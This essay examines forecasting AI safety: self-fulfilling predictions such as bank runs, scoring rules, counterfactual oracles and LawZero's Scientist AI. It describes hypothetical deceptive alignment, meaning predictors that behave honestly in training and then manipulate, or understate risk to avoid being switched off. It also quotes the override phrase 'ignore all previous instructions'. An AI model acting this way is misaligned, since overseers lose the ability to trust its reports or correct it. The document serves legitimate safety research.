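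Aiming only at accuracy is riskier when collecting data can change what is being predicted. Suppose a program forecasting whether a ceasefire will hold can either buy a satellite photograph of the front line or have someone telephone a general to ask about the army's plans. The photograph won't affect the army, but the call may alarm the general into attacking. If the designers score the program on the accuracy of its March forecast, it has a reason to prefer the call, because an attack would end the ceasefire and make the forecast easy. Provoking an attack gains it nothing if they instead score it on how much each option reveals about the plans the army had before the call.

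### Learning causes from other people's experiments

A system can't learn some facts about causes just by observing, however well it chooses what to observe. Suppose a forecaster has records from thousands of districts, and the districts with more army patrols had more violent incidents. Patrols may provoke violence, or commanders may send patrols where violence is already high. Let X be the number of patrols and Y the number of incidents, each measured in standard deviations from its average. In each theory below, the noise is independent of the cause and normally distributed with variance 0.36.

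| | Patrols provoke incidents | Incidents attract patrols |
|---|---|---|
| Equation | Y = 0.8X + noise | X = 0.8Y + noise |
| Average Y where X happens to be 2 | 1.6 | 1.6 |
| Average Y if someone sets X to 2 | 1.6 | 0 |

The theories predict exactly the same records, so more records of this kind can't decide between them. They disagree completely about what would happen if a commander sent more patrols. *Distinguishing cause from effect using observational data* (2014) gives the general rule. If Y = αX + noise, the same data also fit X = βY + noise, with

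β = ασ_X² / (α²σ_X² + σ_E²)

where σ_X² is the variance of X and σ_E² is the variance of the noise in the first equation. Here β is 0.8 / (0.64 + 0.36), which is 0.8 again. A hidden common cause, such as a nearby border, could produce the same pattern even if patrols and incidents had no effect on each other.

Observation can often help show which of two variables causes the other. If a theory limits the form their relationship can take, one direction may fit the data better. Dates also help, since an effect can't come before its cause. But *Bivariate Causal Discovery using Bayesian Model Selection* (2023) explains that when two causal models can produce exactly the same distributions, choosing the one that fits best can't distinguish them, however much data there is.

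An experiment can tell the two theories apart. If a commander picks ten districts at random and sets patrols there to 2, average incidents will be close to 1.6 under one theory and close to 0 under the other. A forecaster that reads the commander's report gets the same evidence as the commander. Lampinen, Chan and colleagues (2023), in *Passive learning of active causal strategies in agents and language models*, stress that experimental results don't become mere observations when a learner reads about the experiment instead of running it. The training data of language models includes many such reports. *Active Causal Experimentalist (ACE)* (2026) points out that scientific writing is full of claims about what happens when someone changes something, and cites tests in which GPT-4 identified the direction of causation substantially more often than chance.

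Lampinen and colleagues also tested whether a system could learn how to experiment from records alone. They generated random networks of five variables and wrote an expert program that changed each variable in turn, worked out the connections, and then used them to push a chosen variable as high as possible. They trained a second system only to imitate records of the expert. The fourth variable never affected the fifth in those records, but was the strongest influence on it in the tests. The imitator still found the connection through its own trials and scored close to the maximum. Follow-up tests showed that observing the new networks without intervening was not enough. The system had learned from records how to experiment and how to use the results to pursue a goal, but it still had to experiment on an untested network to learn its connections.

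A system may also have the right experimental records and fail to use them. In *Evidence-Type Competition*, Xun (2026) built artificial worlds in which a hidden factor made Y tend to be low when X was high, although raising X actually raised Y. Small language models with about 26 million parameters were given four records from a world and predicted Y at different settings of X. A model given four experimental records got the direction right in 41 of 50 worlds. One given two experimental and two observational records got it right in 18 and reversed it in 19, and one given only observational records reversed it in 29.

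When Xun deleted the observations from the mixed model's input, the model got the direction right in seven of nine worlds. It had learned to use experiments, but the misleading observations overrode them. At 0.93 billion parameters, the reversal rate was still about 32% with mixed records, against 6% with experiments alone. These models are tiny and their worlds are artificial, so the percentages are weak evidence about the best current systems. But a passive learner reads casual observations alongside experimental results and has to learn which to trust when they conflict.

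### What LawZero's predictor leaves undone

Reading about other people's experiments doesn't help if nobody has run the relevant one. Fornasiere and colleagues accept this limit. If two theories fit all past observations equally well, their Scientist AI averages over both and has no drive to find an experiment that would distinguish them. Suppose it gives each of two theories about patrols a probability of one half, and a general asks whether a district with patrols set to 2 would have more incidents than average. One theory gives 99.6% and the other 50%, so the AI answers about 75%. That answer accurately reflects its uncertainty, but a trial in ten districts would almost always show which theory was right and move the answer close to 100% or close to 50%.

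Bengio and colleagues note that their framework can't distinguish a theory in which an object's mass in kilograms causes its mass in pounds from one in which the pounds cause the kilograms. This ambiguity is harmless, because nobody needs to know which theory is right. Ambiguity matters much more at the edge of science, where researchers care most about the theories that existing data can't separate.

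To fill such gaps, Bengio and colleagues rely on people, or on a scaffold that auditors can read, to choose the searches and experiments. The predictor receives the results only as evidence. It can use a retrieved document immediately as part of a question, but the observed effects of its own published forecasts can enter training only through the dataset of a later run. If a learned program chooses which tools to use, its designers should define success as improving J, the predictor's training objective, and not as causing anything in the world.

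J is zero only when the predictor's answers match the probabilities that follow from its prior assumptions and a fixed dataset. Provoking a war to make forecasting easier would not improve J, because it wouldn't change that dataset, and neither would running an experiment that reveals something new. A program that picks experiments would need another measure of success, and Bengio and colleagues leave the design of a fully agentic version to later work. They also require the data to become more informative about true causes as the dataset grows, so in some fields somebody must keep running good experiments.

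A simple program could pick experiments by using the predictor to estimate what each possible trial would show if each theory were true, then choosing the trial whose expected results differ most between theories. Together, the program and the predictor would be a planner whose goal is to gain information. LawZero has therefore moved agency from the predictor to the code and people around it, but the process of discovery still involves agency.

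If the rule that selects experiments is moved outside the predictor, people can read it, veto a trial that would endanger a district, and change the rule without retraining the predictor. But *A Safety Guarantee and Its Boundary* objects that no theorem about training can guarantee that the scaffold stays free of goals, so people have to commit to this and enforce it. And if a learned program chose the experiments, as it probably would in a difficult science, auditors could no longer find the whole strategy by reading the code.

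LawZero also gives the job of choosing what to consider to a separate component, the generator. It proposes hypotheses and arguments, and the predictor estimates how likely they are to be true. This partly answers Benson-Tilsen's worry that the users of a superhuman system might not know what to ask. Fornasiere and colleagues don't require the generator to be neutral, since the predictor can reject a self-serving argument. However, the generator could still mislead by omission. If it never proposed that incidents attract patrols, the general might hear a figure much closer to 99.6% than to 75%. LawZero intends to train the generator to propose the statements most relevant to each question, which should make such omissions rarer.

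### Ten thousand agents on one problem

In September 2026 OpenAI used AI agents to solve one of the Millennium Prize problems, seven mathematical questions for which the Clay Mathematics Institute offers $1 million each. The problem concerns the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move. For about 90 years nobody knew whether smooth motion in three dimensions could break down. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) presents a computer-checked proof that it can, because a fluid that starts at rest, under a smooth outside force, can develop speeds that grow without limit in a finite time.

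A group of about 10,000 agents found the proof about 88 hours after OpenAI launched the first of them. They could run code, read a stored copy of the internet and message each other, and they sent 2.7 million messages. According to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?*, OpenAI estimated that a similar effort would have cost a customer $15 million.

Nobody could have looked this answer up. The agents had to keep choosing what to try next, so the case supports Gwern's view that a system gains a lot from directing its own thinking. OpenAI's staff also supplied some of the direction, asking some groups to prove that solutions always stay smooth and others to prove that solutions can break down. Nearly 100 agents first took about 50 hours to settle a related question about the Euler equations, which leave out viscosity. The staff then moved agents over from other problems, showed them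 the Euler result, and used OpenAI's coding tool Codex to pass the most useful ideas between groups.

The case also shows why companies are likely to choose this route. OpenAI began the effort on September 1 after hearing a rumour that others had solved two of the prize problems. It later realised the rumour was about the mathematicians Tristan Buckmaster and Levent Alpöge, who had solved a version of the Euler problem. Buckmaster has asked whether OpenAI's model benefited from drafts the two had put into Codex. OpenAI denies that its staff or agents saw the work, but can't rule out that de-identified data from the pair's use of its products helped improve its models. Either way, a company that waited for people to choose every line of attack would have struggled to keep up.

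One success doesn't rule out other routes. Nobody tried the same model and computing power in LawZero's arrangement, where a generator proposes proof steps and a neutral predictor estimates which are true. Such a system might have taken far longer, or failed. Buckmaster and Alpöge worked for months with AI assistance on the simpler Euler equations, building on a method that two other mathematicians had developed. Their result shows that people can supply much of the direction, at least on an easier problem and at a slower pace.

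Mathematics is also unusual in needing no experiments. Everything the agents had to discover followed from the equations, so they never faced the problem of the patrols, where the answer depends on what happens when somebody intervenes. In medicine or engineering, a system that directs its own research would eventually have to ask for a trial or a prototype.

Once a proof exists, a system can learn the result without having searched for it. LawZero's data format treats proven statements as facts, so a predictor trained later could know that the Navier–Stokes equations break down and use this in its other predictions. But it would learn such results only after somebody else had run the agents that found them.

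## Forecasts that change what they forecast

A forecast of heavy traffic sends drivers to other roads, and a bank that expects a borrower to default charges more interest, which makes the default more likely. Perdomo, Zrnic and colleagues (2020) call predictions that influence what they predict "performative" in *Performative Prediction*. The Navier–Stokes equations, by contrast, stay the same whatever anyone announces about them.

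Evidence is enough to determine which probability to report when a forecast can't affect the event. But if announcing a forecast can change the outcome, several different forecasts might each come true once announced, or none might. Knowledge alone then doesn't determine which forecast the system gives, and whatever else does could lead it to behave strategically, even if its developers meant it only to predict.

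### A bank run with two true forecasts

Suppose an AI system knows that a newspaper will publish its estimate of the chance that a certain bank will fail this month. The system also knows how the estimate will affect that chance. If the estimate is below 0.5, depositors leave their money where it is, and the true chance of failure is 0.10. If the estimate is 0.5 or higher, so many of them rush to withdraw that the true chance is 0.99.

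If the announcement were 0.30, the true chance would be 0.10, and if it were 0.70, the true chance would be 0.99, so both announcements would be wrong. Only 0.10 and 0.99 are self-consistent, meaning they remain correct after depositors read them.

Let q be the announced chance and f(q) the true chance that follows. With the logarithmic penalty used earlier for the tumour classifier, the average penalty is

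−f(q) ln q − (1 − f(q)) ln(1 − q)

| Announced chance | True chance that follows | Average penalty |
|---|---|---|
| 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.325 |
| 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.441 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.365 |
| 0.99 | 0.99 | 0.056 |

A bank that is almost certain to fail is easier to predict than one that will probably survive. A system that chose its announcements for accuracy alone would therefore announce a 0.99 chance of failure and cause the run, even though it had no goal of harming the bank. If it did this to a hundred banks, about 99 would fail, so its record would look excellent.

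Working out f(q) and finding the values of q that equal f(q) are both prediction, and neither requires a preference for calm or panic. The system becomes strategic only when it compares 0.325 with 0.056 and announces the forecast with the smaller penalty. It is then using the planner's formula, with the announcement as the action and accuracy as U. If its designers kept f(q) the same but rewarded it when banks survive, it would announce 0.10. A system that gave the whole table to anyone who asked would know just as much about bank runs without choosing between the forecasts.

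### Past data and live scores

A system fitted to past data never makes that comparison. Suppose its records come from months in which the newspaper announced 0.10 and one bank in ten failed. On those records, the average penalty is 0.325 for a forecast of 0.10 and about 4.1 for a forecast of 0.99. Training therefore pushes the system strongly away from 0.99, even though 0.99 would have been accurate if the newspaper had printed it.

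Developers usually retrain a model as new data arrive. *Dissecting Performative Prediction* (2026) describes a cycle in which developers fit a model, release it, and thereby change the data. Perdomo and colleagues call a model "performatively stable" if refitting it to the data it produces would leave it unchanged. They call it "performatively optimal" if no other model would have a lower loss when each is scored on the data it produces. In the bank example, both 0.10 and 0.99 are stable, but only 0.99 is optimal.

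Retraining can reach either of the two, depending on where it starts. A first announcement of 0.45 leads to 0.10, and one of 0.55 leads to 0.99. A forecaster with no preference can therefore set off a run with an unlucky first guess. A good record doesn't rule this out, because the panic forecast matches the outcomes it brings about as well as the calm one does. *Revisiting the Predictability of Performative, Social Events* (2025) proves that forecasts that match their outcomes in a demanding sense are also stable.

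Perdomo and colleagues prove that retraining converges on a stable model if the loss function is well behaved and the data don't change too much when the model changes. Under similar conditions, the stable and optimal models are also close together. The sudden panic at 0.5 violates the condition on the data, which is why the calm forecast can be so far from the optimal one.

The stable forecast and the one with the lowest squared error differ even when the outcome responds only weakly to the forecast. In a simplified form of Perdomo and colleagues' example, a coin lands heads with probability 0.5 + μ + εθ after a forecast of 0.5 + θ, so ε measures the forecast's influence. The stable forecast has θ = μ/(1 − ε), and the lowest-error forecast has θ = μ/(1 − 2ε). If μ and ε are both 0.2, the stable forecast is 75%, which matches the true chance. The lowest-error forecast is 83%, although the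 true chance is then only 77%. Its error is lower because the exaggeration makes the coin more predictable, which reduces the squared error by more than the small loss of accuracy adds.

Oesterheld, Treutlein and colleagues (2023) show in *Incentivizing honest performative predictions with proper scoring rules* that this is typical. A proper scoring rule gives honest reports the best expected score, provided that the forecast doesn't influence the outcome. They prove under fairly mild assumptions that when a forecast does have influence, the best-scoring one almost never equals the probability that results from announcing it, leaving aside forecasts of 0% and 100%. In their version of the bank run, depositors respond gradually, and announcing a 10%, 60% or 90% chance of a run would make that the true chance. But the best announcement under the logarithmic rule is about 97%, which makes the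 true chance about 94%. So a system rewarded for the accuracy of its published forecasts may cause the run and also misreport how likely it is.

This can happen without any forecaster planning it. Suppose a company runs ten forecasters at ten newspapers and keeps the one with the best live score. If one of them happens to start at 0.99, it wins, and the company has selected it for an effect that the forecaster never calculated. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (2020) describes the same risk in a content recommender whose developers score it on how accurately it predicts clicks. The paper adds that a learner may begin to exploit the opportunity to change its users only after somebody alters the training method.

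### Langosco's argument

Lauro Langosco argues in *Some reasons why a predictor wants to be a consequentialist* that careful training on fixed data may not be enough to keep a predictor from becoming a consequentialist. Langosco uses the term for a system that pursues its objective as an expected-utility maximiser would and rules out no route to it, including manipulating people or hacking its own hardware. For example, if the objective is to predict what a camera will show, the best strategy is to seize the camera and make it show nothing forever.

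The obvious fix is to train the predictor on a fixed set of data and never act on its outputs during training, so that training never rewards manipulation. Langosco replies that a sufficiently general predictor will know that people act on its forecasts once it is in use. By then, training has shaped the thousands of small decisions it makes each second, about which inputs to attend to and which calculations to run, to improve accuracy. When the system becomes able to do something new, such as take over more computing power, it would naturally use that ability to improve accuracy too. Langosco grants that this doesn't necessarily follow, but offers it as the default assumption.

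A reply under the post objects that nobody builds predictors this way. When developers fit a new model to data gathered while an old one was in use, the old model has already affected that data, and training doesn't reward the new model for changing it. If part of the network distorts a forecast to make later ones easier, that forecast becomes less accurate, and training weakens that part.

Langosco answers that a clever enough system would forecast honestly during training and manipulate only afterwards. The critic points out that the same reasoning would allow a system that forecasts honestly in training and then displays a picture of a paperclip. A system that changes its behavior after training would also have to develop through clumsier versions, which would sometimes mistake training for real use and get corrected.

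The critic is right about what fitting to past data rewards, as the penalty of 4.1 for the panic forecast illustrates. Deciding well where to direct attention is also very different from wanting a high score by any means. But the reply holds only for developers who really do ignore live results. It also leaves open whether training could produce a concealed goal by accident, which depends on how networks learn.

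### Scoring only the answers nobody reads

Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, start from the pessimistic assumption that the system already wants to manipulate people. Their "counterfactual oracle" gets a reward only when nobody sees its answer. With some small probability, an automatic system intercepts the answer, waits to see what happens, and scores it. In every other case the oracle gets nothing and shuts down before anyone reads what it wrote. The reward is

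R = I × S(F, o)

where I is 1 if the answer goes unread and 0 otherwise, and S is a proper score for the answer o when the quantity in question turns out to be F.

The oracle therefore reports what it expects to happen if nobody reads its forecast. Suppose the bank would have a 0.10 chance of failing in a month without a forecast. Announcing 0.99 can no longer increase the oracle's reward, because the announcement causes a run only when people read it, and the oracle gets no reward in those cases. It still chooses its answers to earn reward, but their effect on readers doesn't change that reward.

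The drawback is that the answer may be wrong when people read it. If rumours would put the bank's chance of failure at 0.30 without a forecast, the oracle would output 0.30, depositors would calm down, and the true chance would be 0.10. Armstrong and O'Rourke measured this error by training a small network to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. When people read a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would otherwise have been plus 60% of the prediction. For a company that would have earned 6, the correct counterfactual answer is 6, but publishing it raises the profit to 7.8. The self-consistent forecast is 10.5. The network's error fell to zero on unread answers but stayed well above zero on published ones.

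Sometimes people want this kind of error. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) points out that someone who asks about future risks would like the predictions to be self-defeating. For example, an oracle that predicts how many people an epidemic would infect if nobody were warned gives the government a reason to keep the actual number lower.

The unread cases must also be real and resemble the cases that matter. The oracle learns only from them, so if one answer in a hundred goes unread, it learns from only a hundred of every ten thousand questions. If the question is whether a treatment works, somebody must test the treatment even though nobody has seen the oracle's advice. The operators also cannot ask a second oracle the same question, because the first might then predict the world in which they read the second one's answer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* proposes a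 variant in which the unread cases occur only in the model that the oracle uses for planning, so no real answers are lost. According to a comment under Langosco's post, another problem is that people who receive a blank answer know that something unusual has happened and may behave differently because of it.

Armstrong and O'Rourke's other design lets the oracle choose only from a short list of safe answers. That might stop it from talking its way out of confinement, but it wouldn't prevent a bank run, since "yes" is enough to start one. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn against asking this oracle any question where an unlikely answer could become likely because the oracle gave it.

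### Changing how forecasters earn their score

Other researchers still let people read the forecasts but change the scoring rule. Chan's *Scoring Rules for Performative Binary Prediction* (2022) constructs a simple class of rules that discourages manipulation in a model of yes-or-no forecasts with audits. Oesterheld and colleagues show that, when there are two possible outcomes and the forecast's influence is limited, a suitable rule can make the highest-scoring report arbitrarily close to a self-consistent one. They also prove that this is impossible with more than two outcomes. A self-consistent forecast can still be a bad one, as the announcement that ruins the bank is.

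*Conditional Forecasts and Proper Scoring Rules for Reliable and Accurate Performative Predictions* (Boeken, Zoeter and Mooij, 2025) proposes scoring a forecast by the gap between it and the probabilities it brings about. In the bank example, forecasts of 0.10 and 0.99 both have a gap of zero, so the forecaster is no longer rewarded for causing a run, but it still isn't rewarded for avoiding one.

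Boeken and colleagues also recommend asking for forecasts that are conditional on how people respond. In a simple version of their Covid example, a government imposes social distancing if the forecast chance of many cases is above one half. Distancing always prevents an outbreak, which otherwise always happens. No single forecast can be right, because a warning leads to distancing and a reassuring forecast doesn't. But "many cases without distancing, few with it" is correct whatever the government does. The method works if the forecast affects the outcome only through the response it is conditional on. For the bank, the conditional forecast would be that it will fail if depositors panic and probably won't if they don't, which is of little use to a depositor who wants to know whether the others will panic.

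Conditional forecasts can give a forecaster a new reason to lie. *Joint Scoring Rules* (Hudson, 2025) gives the example of a hospital where patients of a certain kind have a 90% chance of dying without extra care and a 20% chance with it. The hospital can check only the forecast for the treatment it actually gives. If the forecaster is honest, the patients get extra care, and the forecaster's average logarithmic penalty is 0.50. If it falsely says that their risk with extra care is 95%, the hospital doesn't give them that care and never checks the false forecast. The average penalty for the accurate 90% forecast is only 0.33. Hudson cites a 2010 proof by Othman and Sandholm that this problem is general. If a user always takes the action that looks best, no scoring rule that treats all outcomes alike can guarantee that a single forecaster will lead the user to the best choice.

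Hudson's solution is to use at least two forecasters and reward each with its own score minus the average of the others' scores. If both say 95%, either can gain by telling the truth. The hospital follows the more hopeful forecast for each treatment, so it gives the extra care, and the honest forecaster's average penalty is 0.50 while its rival's is 2.41. When both are honest, neither can get ahead by steering the hospital towards a more predictable treatment, because that would improve both scores equally. Hudson proves that, if the forecasters know the true probabilities, honesty is an equilibrium and every equilibrium leads the user to the best action. Among rules that treat all outcomes alike, only zero-sum rules like this one have this property, and Hudson concludes that such incentives are unlikely to arise by accident.

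The experiments used an artificial world with eight actions and eight outcomes, and the training deliberately rewarded forecasters for influencing the user. Without competition, accuracy across all the actions rose at first and then fell sharply, and the user's results stopped improving. When each model competed against a copy of itself, both accuracy and the user's results kept rising. Competition between two slightly different versions of a model also removed manipulation the model had already learned, and it worked faster and more completely than removing the reward for influence.

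The method has so far worked only in this toy setting, and the proofs assume that the forecasters share the same information. Users also have to describe their options in enough detail. If a diner asks about restaurants but not dishes, the forecasters can still influence what the diner orders. More fundamentally, competition removes the advantage that a forecaster interested only in its score would get from steering the user, but it doesn't protect against a forecaster that favours an outcome for some other reason.

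### Advice that doesn't need to persuade

Drexler makes a similar distinction for systems that recommend actions. Suppose a regulator asks how to rescue the bank, which will fail if the regulator does nothing, and the best plan has an 80% chance of working. The regulator has a 50% chance of adopting the plan if the system describes it honestly, and a 90% chance if the system plays down the risks. A system optimised to save the bank would play down the risks, because that raises the chance of saving it from 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 to 0.9 × 0.8 = 0.72. A system optimised for results given that the regulator follows the plan would score both descriptions at 0.80, so it would gain nothing by misleading the regulator.

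Like Karnofsky's tool, such an adviser still plans, but it is strategic about the bank and not about the regulator. Drexler suggests asking it for several options, with the costs, benefits and risks of each, and leaving the choice to the client.

This is harder to arrange in training than in theory, because developers see results only for advice that somebody followed. If they score the adviser's estimates only on those cases, they recreate the hospital's problem, and the adviser can improve its score by discouraging plans whose results are hard to predict. Drexler himself worries that if developers compete for users, the most popular advisers may be the ones that optimise their advice for appeal, much as false news stories can attract more attention than true ones.

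### Moving the choice into the scaffold

LawZero's approach is to keep the choice out of the predictor altogether. Bengio and colleagues treat an announcement as an intervention, like a commander setting the number of patrols. The predictor never has to answer "What is the chance that the bank will fail?" while allowing for whatever it is about to say. It answers "What is the chance if the newspaper announces 0.30?", and that question has a single answer. In their notation, a self-consistent announcement q satisfies

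q = Q(y | x, do(Q̃(y | x) = q))

where Q is the predictor's estimate and Q̃ is the forecast that people actually see. The scaffold looks for values that satisfy this condition. If it finds several, it chooses among them by explicit rules that auditors can inspect, such as preferring the forecast that leads to the least predicted harm. In the bank example, that rule picks 0.10.

A second check compares the announcement with silence. Suppose again that the chance of failure is 0.10 if nobody publishes a forecast. Announcing 0.99 would raise the odds of failure from 1:9 to 99:1, a nearly 900-fold increase, so a guardrail set to prevent large increases in harm would block that forecast. Announcing 0.10 would leave the odds unchanged.

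The choice matters even more when many forecasts are self-consistent. Bengio and colleagues imagine a number that moves up or down by one at each step, where any announced chance of moving up between 25% and 75% becomes the true chance. A system could therefore steer the number by choosing among accurate forecasts. They show that a predictor that treats mirror-image futures alike can't push the number towards 5 from both sides, but it could still push it towards 0, because 0 is its own mirror image.

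This requires the predictor to know how people would respond to announcements it has never made. Bengio and colleagues suggest setting up small artificial cases in which forecasts affect outcomes and adding the results to the training data. But depositors in a real panic may behave quite differently from people in a toy experiment, and bank runs are rare, so real data is scarce.

The rules also have to be chosen carefully when no forecast would be accurate once announced. Suppose the hospital asks for a single forecast and gives extra care only to patients whose announced risk of death is above 70%. Announcing 90% lowers the true risk to 20%, while announcing 20% leaves it at 90%. In such cases, Bengio and colleagues allow the scaffold to pick the forecast with the smallest gap between the announced and true chances. Here that forecast is 70%, which is 20 points too low, so the patients don't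 get the extra care that would save most of them. The check against silence wouldn't catch the mistake, because these patients would also have had a 90% chance of dying without any forecast. Bengio and colleagues acknowledge that this check assumes silence is the safe option. Someone at the hospital would need to write a rule that takes the number of deaths into account.

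## Whether training a predictor can give it hidden goals

Moving the choice of forecast into the scaffold helps only if the predictor's answers are honest. A predictor that favoured a bank run could report that a harmful announcement would calm depositors, and the scaffold's rules would then select it. Such a predictor could arise without anyone designing it. A network might develop a goal of its own while it learns to predict, or the best explanation of its data might contain agents who manipulate whoever consults the predictor.

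### An optimiser inside the network

In 2019 the AI safety researcher Evan Hubinger and colleagues pointed out that training is a search for a network with a low loss, and that the network it finds may run a search of its own, as a chess program does when it compares moves. They called such a network a "mesa-optimiser". Its goal may differ from the loss that training reduced, much as people's desires differ from what evolution selected for.

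Search can make a predictor more accurate. For example, a network that predicts a grandmaster's next move will do better if it can work out which moves are good. That search is harmless as long as it only helps to predict what the grandmaster will do. The worry is that a network might also search its own possible answers for those that lead to a result it favours.

Hubinger and colleagues paid particular attention to a case they called deceptive alignment, in which a network has a goal that concerns the world after training and knows that it is being trained. Inaccurate answers would change its weights, and perhaps its goal, so it has a reason to predict accurately during training and pursue its goal later.

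Training data alone can't rule out hidden goals. Two networks could give identical answers to every training question even if only one stays honest in use. The other might report a 2% risk instead of 20% whenever the honest answer would lead somebody to switch it off. Both have the same training loss, so which one training produces depends on other things, such as how common each kind of network is and how easily training reaches it.

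The philosopher Joe Carlsmith has described an argument that dangerous networks are the more common kind, because a network that schemes can have almost any long-term goal and still score well, whereas one that doesn't scheme needs a fairly specific goal. Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, quoted in *Many arguments for AI x-risk are wrong*, reply that this kind of counting provides almost no evidence, because the same reasoning would show that neural networks can't cope with new data. Suppose a network sorts images into ten classes and gets every training image right. There are 10^1000 possible sets of answers for the next 1,000 images, and nearly all of them are about 90% wrong, yet trained networks usually get most new images right. A count of possibilities is informative only if it reflects how training selects among them.

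Hubinger and other researchers have since argued that predictors are the easiest case of the problem they know of, because the objective is so simple. This claim is relative to other kinds of training, so it doesn't establish how likely a hidden goal is.

### Agents inside an explanation

Paul Christiano, another AI safety researcher, raised a problem that would affect even a perfect predictor, and *The Solomonoff Prior is Malign* sets out the argument at length. Solomonoff induction gives short programs the most weight in its average, and some of these simulate whole universes, since simple laws can have very complicated results. Intelligent beings might evolve in one of these universes and realise that a predictor elsewhere is using programs like theirs to guide important decisions. They could then make their universe output correct data for years, so that their program kept its weight,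 and then output a false prediction when it mattered most.

The honest program needs many bits, because it has to specify the laws of physics and then the place in the universe that the data come from. A program containing manipulators would also be long, but it might not have to specify the place, because they could work out for themselves which predictors were worth influencing. Researchers disagree about whether this would save enough bits to give the program much weight.

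A small difference in program length would greatly change the average prediction. Suppose the honest program gives a 60% chance that a certain decision leads to disaster, and the manipulators' program gives 0%. If the manipulators' program is ten bits longer, the average stays at 59.9%. If it is ten bits shorter, the average falls to 0.06%. Past data can't correct this, because both programs have predicted the past equally well.

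No real network runs Solomonoff induction, but a similar problem could arise if someone asks a predictor what a research paper from 2035 will say. If an AI system will probably write that paper, an accurate prediction is whatever that system would write. The predictor's answer would then include any attempt by that system to manipulate the reader, even though the predictor would have no goal of its own.

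### Separating claims from facts

The 2026 safety paper by Bengio and colleagues at LawZero is the fullest attempt to answer both worries. It first addresses the training data, because much human writing expresses goals, flattery or deceit, and a system that learns to continue such text may learn to imitate them. LawZero would therefore rewrite the data before training, in a step called contextualisation.

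Contextualisation turns every record into either a fact or a "communication act". Only direct measurements, the output of executed code, and proven statements are written as facts. Everything else is written as "source S said X", with a date and a place. In the examples from LawZero's *The Case for Scientist AI*, the average temperature in Zagreb in 2024 can be a fact, but a claim that the world will warm by at least 1.5°C by 2035 enters the data only as something a named source said. If a web page contains the words "ignore all previous instructions", they are stored as something somebody wrote, so the predictor has no instruction to follow.

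The predictor then has to estimate separately whether X is true. Suppose it puts the chance that an army will withdraw at 50%, and the army's general then announces a withdrawal. If generals who plan to withdraw say so 90% of the time, and generals who don't plan to still say so 60% of the time, the announcement raises the chance only to 60%. A system that only imitated generals would learn to produce the announcement without having to judge whether it was true.

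The target of training is the Bayesian posterior, the probability that follows from the prior assumptions and the data:

Q(y | x) ≈ P₀(y | x, D)

Here Q is the predictor's answer, P₀ is the prior, and D is the fixed dataset. The prior covers causal models of the world and favours those with short descriptions.

The 2026 paper calls the component that proposes hypotheses the "Explainer". If the question is whether a bank will fail, the Explainer might propose that the bank is hiding losses. If the predictor gives that a 20% chance, and puts the chance of failure at 70% with hidden losses and 5% without, its overall estimate of the chance of failure is 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 18%. Whenever a source asserts X, the Explainer must include "X is true" among the possible explanations. This gives the predictor practice in judging whether claims are true, even in fields where the data contain few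 confirmed facts.

The Explainer also makes lying harder. A predictor with the goal of hiding the bank's problems could not just answer 2%, because that would contradict its estimates of 20%, 70% and 5%, and training penalises contradictions. It would also have to distort those estimates and its answers to related questions about the bank's accounts.

But a network might know something that it can't or doesn't put into words. "Eliciting latent knowledge" is the problem of getting a system to report what it knows when the training data show only what people would say. Bengio, in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK*, accepts that the predictor might not report everything it knows, but argues that with enough data and computing power, people could trust it when it was confident. For instance, the predictor would then very rarely give more than a 95% chance to something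 that the posterior puts below 90%. The proof assumes that the predictor's answers approach the posterior on the questions people ask in practice. Bengio also says he can't completely rule out that the meaning of a statement might drift inside the network, so that "the bank is hiding losses" came to stand for something else.

Contextualisation is still a list of requirements, and no finished algorithm meets them. Somebody has to build a program that can sort an enormous amount of text and rarely mistakes a claim for a fact. *Some Thoughts on Bengio's Scientist AI* expresses doubt that the approach can work at all, because a system trained on human text could again end up playing a malicious character. Labelling each character's words as something a person said should reduce the network's tendency to imitate them. The network will still know about malicious characters, though, because it needs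 that knowledge to explain what they say.

### Training with no stake in the future

The second main part of the design is consequence invariance, meaning that no training signal depends on what the predictor's outputs cause. Training therefore never rewards the predictor for making its forecast more accurate by, for example, causing a bank run.

Consequence invariance applies to how developers select a network as well as how they reward it. Developers usually save several versions of a network during training and release the best one. The rule forbids choosing the version whose forecasts did best in live use, which is what the company with ten newspaper forecasters did. It also forbids choosing a version based on the predicted consequences of its forecasts. The predictor still learns to answer questions about what its forecasts would cause, and training corrects those answers towards the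 posterior like any others.

Bengio and colleagues suggest one way to build this. The network would learn about the past and causes from the dataset, then use those beliefs to predict the future. Errors in these predictions could not change the beliefs. If they could, training might favour a false belief about the past because it made the future look easier to predict. They haven't yet shown that this construction meets their formal definition.

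The formal definition of consequence invariance uses futures that are equivalent under the prior. Suppose forecasts can nudge a pointer around a dial with 12 positions, and the pointer starts at a random position. Relabelling the positions doesn't change the predictor's information, so a consequence-invariant predictor must respond in the same way at every position. It therefore can't steer the pointer towards 3 in particular. Bengio and colleagues prove that the posterior has this property. They don't require it of a partly trained network, which will make errors that favour some positions by chance, but they do require training to treat a network and its relabelled counterpart in the same way.

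The protection applies only where these symmetries hold. Most outcomes people care about are not interchangeable in the way positions on a dial are, and the paper doesn't analyse how many useful symmetries the predictor's language can express. It also concedes that the property is hard to check from a system's answers.

Consequence invariance removes the reward for making a forecast come true. It does not by itself rule out a mesa-optimiser, whose goal might arise by accident and go unpenalised in training. The safety theorem is meant to cover that case.

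### The safety theorem

The theorem concerns a predictor behind a guardrail. In LawZero's example, a user asks whether a certain procedure would produce a deadly toxin. The predictor estimates a 55% chance that it would, but also a 30% chance that releasing this answer would lead to serious harm, so the guardrail withholds it. Because the guardrail relies on the predictor's own estimates of harm, dangerous answers would get through if the predictor consistently underestimated harm.

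The designers first choose a harmful event, such as the system escaping human oversight. They call a predictor dangerous if using it behind the guardrail would raise the odds of that event by more than a set amount, compared with never answering at all. Bengio and colleagues then sort all possible predictors into narrow bands, so that those in a band have nearly the same loss. Their bound is

P(training produces a dangerous predictor) ≤ C_bad × R_shell

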